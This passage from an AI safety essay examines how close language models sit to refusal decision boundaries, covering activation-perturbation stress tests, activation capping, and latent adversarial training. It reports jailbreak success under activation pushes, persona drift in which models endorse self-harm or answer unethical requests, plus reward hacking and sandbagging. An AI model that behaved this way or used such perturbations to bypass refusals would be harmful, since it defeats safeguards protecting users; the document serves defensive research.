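2. At several layers, search for the shortest push that brings the margin to zero, starting from several directions.
3. Sample full responses just before and just after the crossing to confirm that the behaviour changes.
4. Report the distances as shares of the activation's norm, along with results for random pushes.

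The report should include the shortest distances as well as the median. If the median request flips at 30% of the norm but 1% of requests flip at 2%, reporting only the median hides the requests that matter most. Each distance is an upper limit on the smallest change that would flip the behaviour. The developer could also include other disturbances, such as steering that reduces test awareness or the noise that sometimes exposes sandbagging.

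Existing tests mostly use pushes of a fixed size. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, added random vectors to the activations of 12 open models, one layer at a time. In two chat models, about 90% or more of harmful requests led to an unsafe response when one layer or another was perturbed, but fewer than half did when the perturbation was at the single most vulnerable layer.

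Gu and colleagues gave each perturbation vector the same mean and standard deviation as the activation it disturbed, so the vector is as long as the activation itself, although they call these perturbations small. The result shows that refusals can fail under a large random disturbance, but it doesn't measure how close the boundary is.

*TrajGuard* (2026) models the region of activation space that malicious requests occupy, then measures how far a jailbreak's activation has to move in random directions to leave it. It uses these distances to choose which layers to monitor for an alarm that runs while the model writes. But the edge of the region is a statistical cutoff, and crossing it doesn't necessarily change the model's behaviour.

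Ordinary changes to a model can also weaken its refusals. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) found that safety training can remain fragile under noise in the weights or activations and under quantization, which saves memory by storing weights with fewer digits. A developer who releases a compressed model should therefore test that version too.

The computation seems affordable for a large developer. Suppose the test covers 200 requests of 500 tokens at five layers, with ten starting directions and 100 search steps each. That takes a million forward and backward passes over a total of 500 million tokens, compared with perhaps 20 trillion tokens in training. Reasoning models would need much more computation, because their prefixes can be thousands of tokens long and the experimenter has to resample many chains of thought.

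Access is a greater obstacle for outsiders, since the test requires activations and gradients that companies rarely share. Behavioural tests don't need this access. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) predicted which of 82 models were susceptible to jailbreaks by comparing their behaviour with that of models already evaluated. They reached an AUPRC of 0.94 with about 98% fewer test prompts than a full evaluation. A boundary test would have to reveal something these methods miss to justify the extra access. Detailed knowledge of a model's weak points also helps attackers, so developers have a reason to restrict it.

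### Keeping activations within a range

Activation capping changes an activation only when it leaves a chosen range. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) developed it in *The Assistant Axis* to keep models in their default persona. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer questions in that persona and in up to 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost or prophet. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the average activation in the default persona and the average across the roles.

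In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models' activations stayed in the assistant range during coding and writing tasks but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. In one conversation, Llama endorsed a simulated user's wish to leave the world behind.

This drift can be uneven, since one message can move the model a long way. The content of the user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous response. In one example, Qwen played a broker of inside information and answered unethical requests until a series of ordinary how-to questions brought its activations back to the assistant range. It then refused a request about a fake passport in half of the samples, so it was right on the boundary between refusing and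 complying. A monitor would therefore have to check every turn.

Let v be the unit vector towards the assistant end of the axis, and τ the lowest value allowed along it. Capping applies

h → h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

If τ is 5 and the activation's component along v is 3, the formula adds 2 units along v. If the component is 7, the formula changes nothing. Ordinary steering would add the same amount to both activations.

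Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of the values in their role-play data, which was close to the average for the default assistant. They capped eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. On 1,100 prompts that used a persona to elicit harmful answers, capping reduced such answers by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence.

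That is a good result for a simple edit. The attacks originally succeeded 65–89% of the time across the three models, so a 60% reduction would still leave a success rate of about 26–35%. Lu and colleagues also chose the layers and threshold using these same tests, so the benefit might be smaller on new ones. They used simulated users and open models without reasoning, and did not measure where the behaviour flips. A threshold based on a measured boundary might work better, just as steering from English to Chinese worked better when each push was sized to reach a basin.

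Capping one axis also leaves some other problems largely unchanged. *Social Priors* (2026) examined four variants of Qwen3-32B shaped by different descriptions of AI users. All four had moved along the Assistant Axis, but capping barely changed how much they endorsed the claims behind those descriptions. Other behaviours may need their own directions and thresholds. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) uses caps to reduce reward hacking, in which a model games a test instead of doing the task. It reports that thresholds with a stronger effect also alter more of the model's reasoning.

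Even rare side effects matter when most requests are harmless. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) bypassed layers where a probe gave a high probability of a jailbreak. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and preserved 94 of 100 harmless responses. If one request in 1,000 were a jailbreak, the method would disrupt about 77 harmless responses for every jailbreak it stopped. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) cites other work in which steering also reduced accuracy and output quality. It chooses steering settings that keep the model's loss of ability within a set limit, then confirms them on held-out data.

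Xu also tested steering the model towards refusal on the 14 prompts that had produced harmful answers. At the best steering strength, 11 of them no longer produced harmful answers, and all 50 harmless responses in the test stayed harmless and helpful. With so few cases, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 95%, and the method could still make up to 6% of harmless responses harmful or unhelpful.

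A written reminder is a simpler alternative, because it needs no access to activations. *ContextEcho* (2026) counters persona drift in long coding sessions with about 78 tokens that remind the model of its identity and demonstrate the expected format. On four other formats, the reminder raised compliance by 8.1 percentage points, but a similar text that didn't mention the persona worked just as well. Any test of capping should compare it with such a reminder.

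### Training against perturbed activations

Instead of correcting activations during use, a developer can train the model to behave safely when something disturbs them. This is called latent adversarial training. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives a typical procedure:

1. Take a harmful request with one harmful answer and one harmless answer.
2. Keep the weights fixed and use 16 gradient steps to find a push, shorter than 6 units, that favours the harmful answer.
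3. Keep the push in place and update the weights to favour the harmless answer.
4. Repeat for 500 training steps, with pushes at four depths in the model.

For weights θ and a push δ, this amounts to

min over θ, max over δ of [loss(harmless answer) − loss(harmful answer)], with ‖δ‖ < 6

A push that always aims at the same kind of harmful answer may leave other weaknesses in place. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, therefore search for many pushes at once without specifying an answer. As in MELBO, they look for pushes at an early layer that produce large changes in a later one. They average each push's effect over several harmful requests, make each average a column of a matrix and maximise the sum of the matrix's singular values.

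This objective favours varied effects, because two effects of length 1 give a sum of 2 if they are at right angles but only 1.41 if they point the same way. The model then learns to refuse harmful requests under all the pushes while keeping its original responses to harmless requests.

The table compares this method with one that trains against a single targeted push. The attack score is the average harmfulness of responses across seven types of jailbreak, on a scale from 0 to 100. Accuracy is an average over standard benchmarks.

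| Model | Training | Attack score | Harmless borderline requests refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 29.4 | 5.6% | 79.4% |
| | Targeted push | 10.2 | 21.5% | 75.1% |
| | Varied pushes | 4.1 | 12.5% | 76.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 15.7 | 10.0% | 63.9% |
| | Targeted push | 6.6 | 38.4% | 61.9% |
| | Varied pushes | 4.2 | 19.5% | 63.1% |
| Mistral-7B | Original | 50.8 | 1.2% | 58.1% |
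| | Targeted push | 12.7 | 4.7% | 56.8% |
| | Varied pushes | 5.3 | 4.2% | 57.3% |

Both methods made jailbreaks much less effective, which is some of the best evidence that work on activations can protect against real prompts. Accuracy fell modestly, by 0.8 to 4.3 percentage points. Unnecessary refusals were a bigger problem. Even with varied pushes, they roughly doubled in Qwen and Llama and more than tripled in Mistral, although the training data included 1,000 harmless borderline requests from the same benchmark.

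Suppose a harmful request has a refusal margin of +2 and a harmless one has a margin of −1, where a positive margin means the model refuses. Training that adds 2 to both margins makes the refusal of the harmful request more secure, at +4, but also makes the model refuse the harmless request, at +1. To avoid this, training has to widen the gap between the margins of harmful and harmless requests.

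Gu and colleagues trained models to resist random pushes at their most vulnerable layers. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the average success rate of their attack around the most vulnerable layer fell from 57% to 22%, while accuracy fell by 1 point on school maths problems and 4 points on common-sense questions. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the attack's success rate fell only from 35% to 28%. The accuracy losses were small partly because Gu and colleagues blended the trained weights with the original ones to keep common-sense accuracy within 5 points of its original level.

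The penalty on Lyapunov exponents that Kuehn and Wöhrer tested is another possible method, but the evidence comes only from toy classifiers. They suggest that the wider band of uncertain predictions the penalty produces could make attacks easier to detect. In a language model, the wider band could also set off a margin alarm more often.

Training can also remove abilities along with the unwanted behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) studied models that misbehave broadly after training on a narrow harmful task. Removing persona directions from the activations during that training lowered broad misbehaviour from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. But removing the persona directions also kept the model from learning the narrow task. Another method that reduced broad misbehaviour also weakened the model's ability to portray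 a bad character on request.

Once a developer has trained a model against one kind of push, a larger distance to the boundary under that push is weak evidence of safety. The stress test should use other layers and search methods, as well as jailbreaks left out of training.

### The premises behind the argument

The case for boundary measurements rests on four premises: people can find the boundaries, there are few of them, they hold across prompts, and closeness to a boundary predicts real failures. Some uses need only some of these premises. A stress test can search each request separately, so it can work even if there are many boundaries. Capping needs a small number of directions that work across conversations. An alarm is worthwhile only if closeness to a boundary predicts failure.

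The best evidence that researchers can locate decision boundaries comes from work on refusal. Bodin and colleagues pushed the internal state along one direction by varying amounts, which reversed the refusal of over 90% of the harmful requests, and recorded how large a push each request needed. The main objection is that a large push can produce a state that no prompt would. For dishonesty, the closest result is an average threshold in one small model that researchers had trained to hide its ability.

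Evidence is mixed on whether there are only a few boundaries. In experiments by Joad and colleagues, directions from eleven categories of refusal acted almost as a single control. Lu and colleagues found that 4 to 19 components, depending on the model, explained 70% of the variation among average activations for different roles. But Chen and colleagues found that training Qwen against one targeted direction left it more vulnerable than training against 64 varied ones, which worked as well as 512. A few directions may be enough to control refusal without covering every way to bypass it.

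Capping along an axis computed from role-play reduced harmful answers to a separate set of jailbreaks, which is some evidence that directions hold across prompts. But *When Words Are Safe But Actions Kill* (2026) found that a direction for ordinary text jailbreaks worked poorly on requests for dangerous physical actions. In Qwen2.5-3B, it misclassified 163 of 600 examples, and adding a second direction for physical actions only reduced the errors to 148. The simple Gemini probe's failure on long inputs is further evidence that a direction needs testing on the kinds of prompts it will be used on.

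The premise that closeness to a boundary predicts real failures is the least tested. Lu and colleagues had Qwen play various roles, then asked it harmful questions in the next turn. The further its first response was from the assistant end of the axis, the more often it gave harmful answers. Correlations across their models were 0.39 to 0.52, so position on the axis explained about 15–27% of the variation. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant persona, but the demon role led to more harmful answers. The axis also measures distance from a persona, not from a decision boundary.

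A better study would measure the smallest change of internal state that flips the model's response to each of several hundred requests, then test which responses fail under new wordings, long conversations and unfamiliar jailbreaks. It would also test whether the sizes of these changes predict failures better than measures that take less compute, such as the first-token margin and the refusal rate over repeated samples. If they didn't, there would be little reason to search for the changes.

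Even an accurate measure of distance would miss confident failures. If a model mistakes a dangerous request for fiction and has a refusal margin of −8, it will comply about 99.97% of the time. An alarm for small margins will not go off, and the behaviour will be very stable under a stress test. To catch such a case, an overseer has to check whether the response is harmful, regardless of the model's distance from the boundary.
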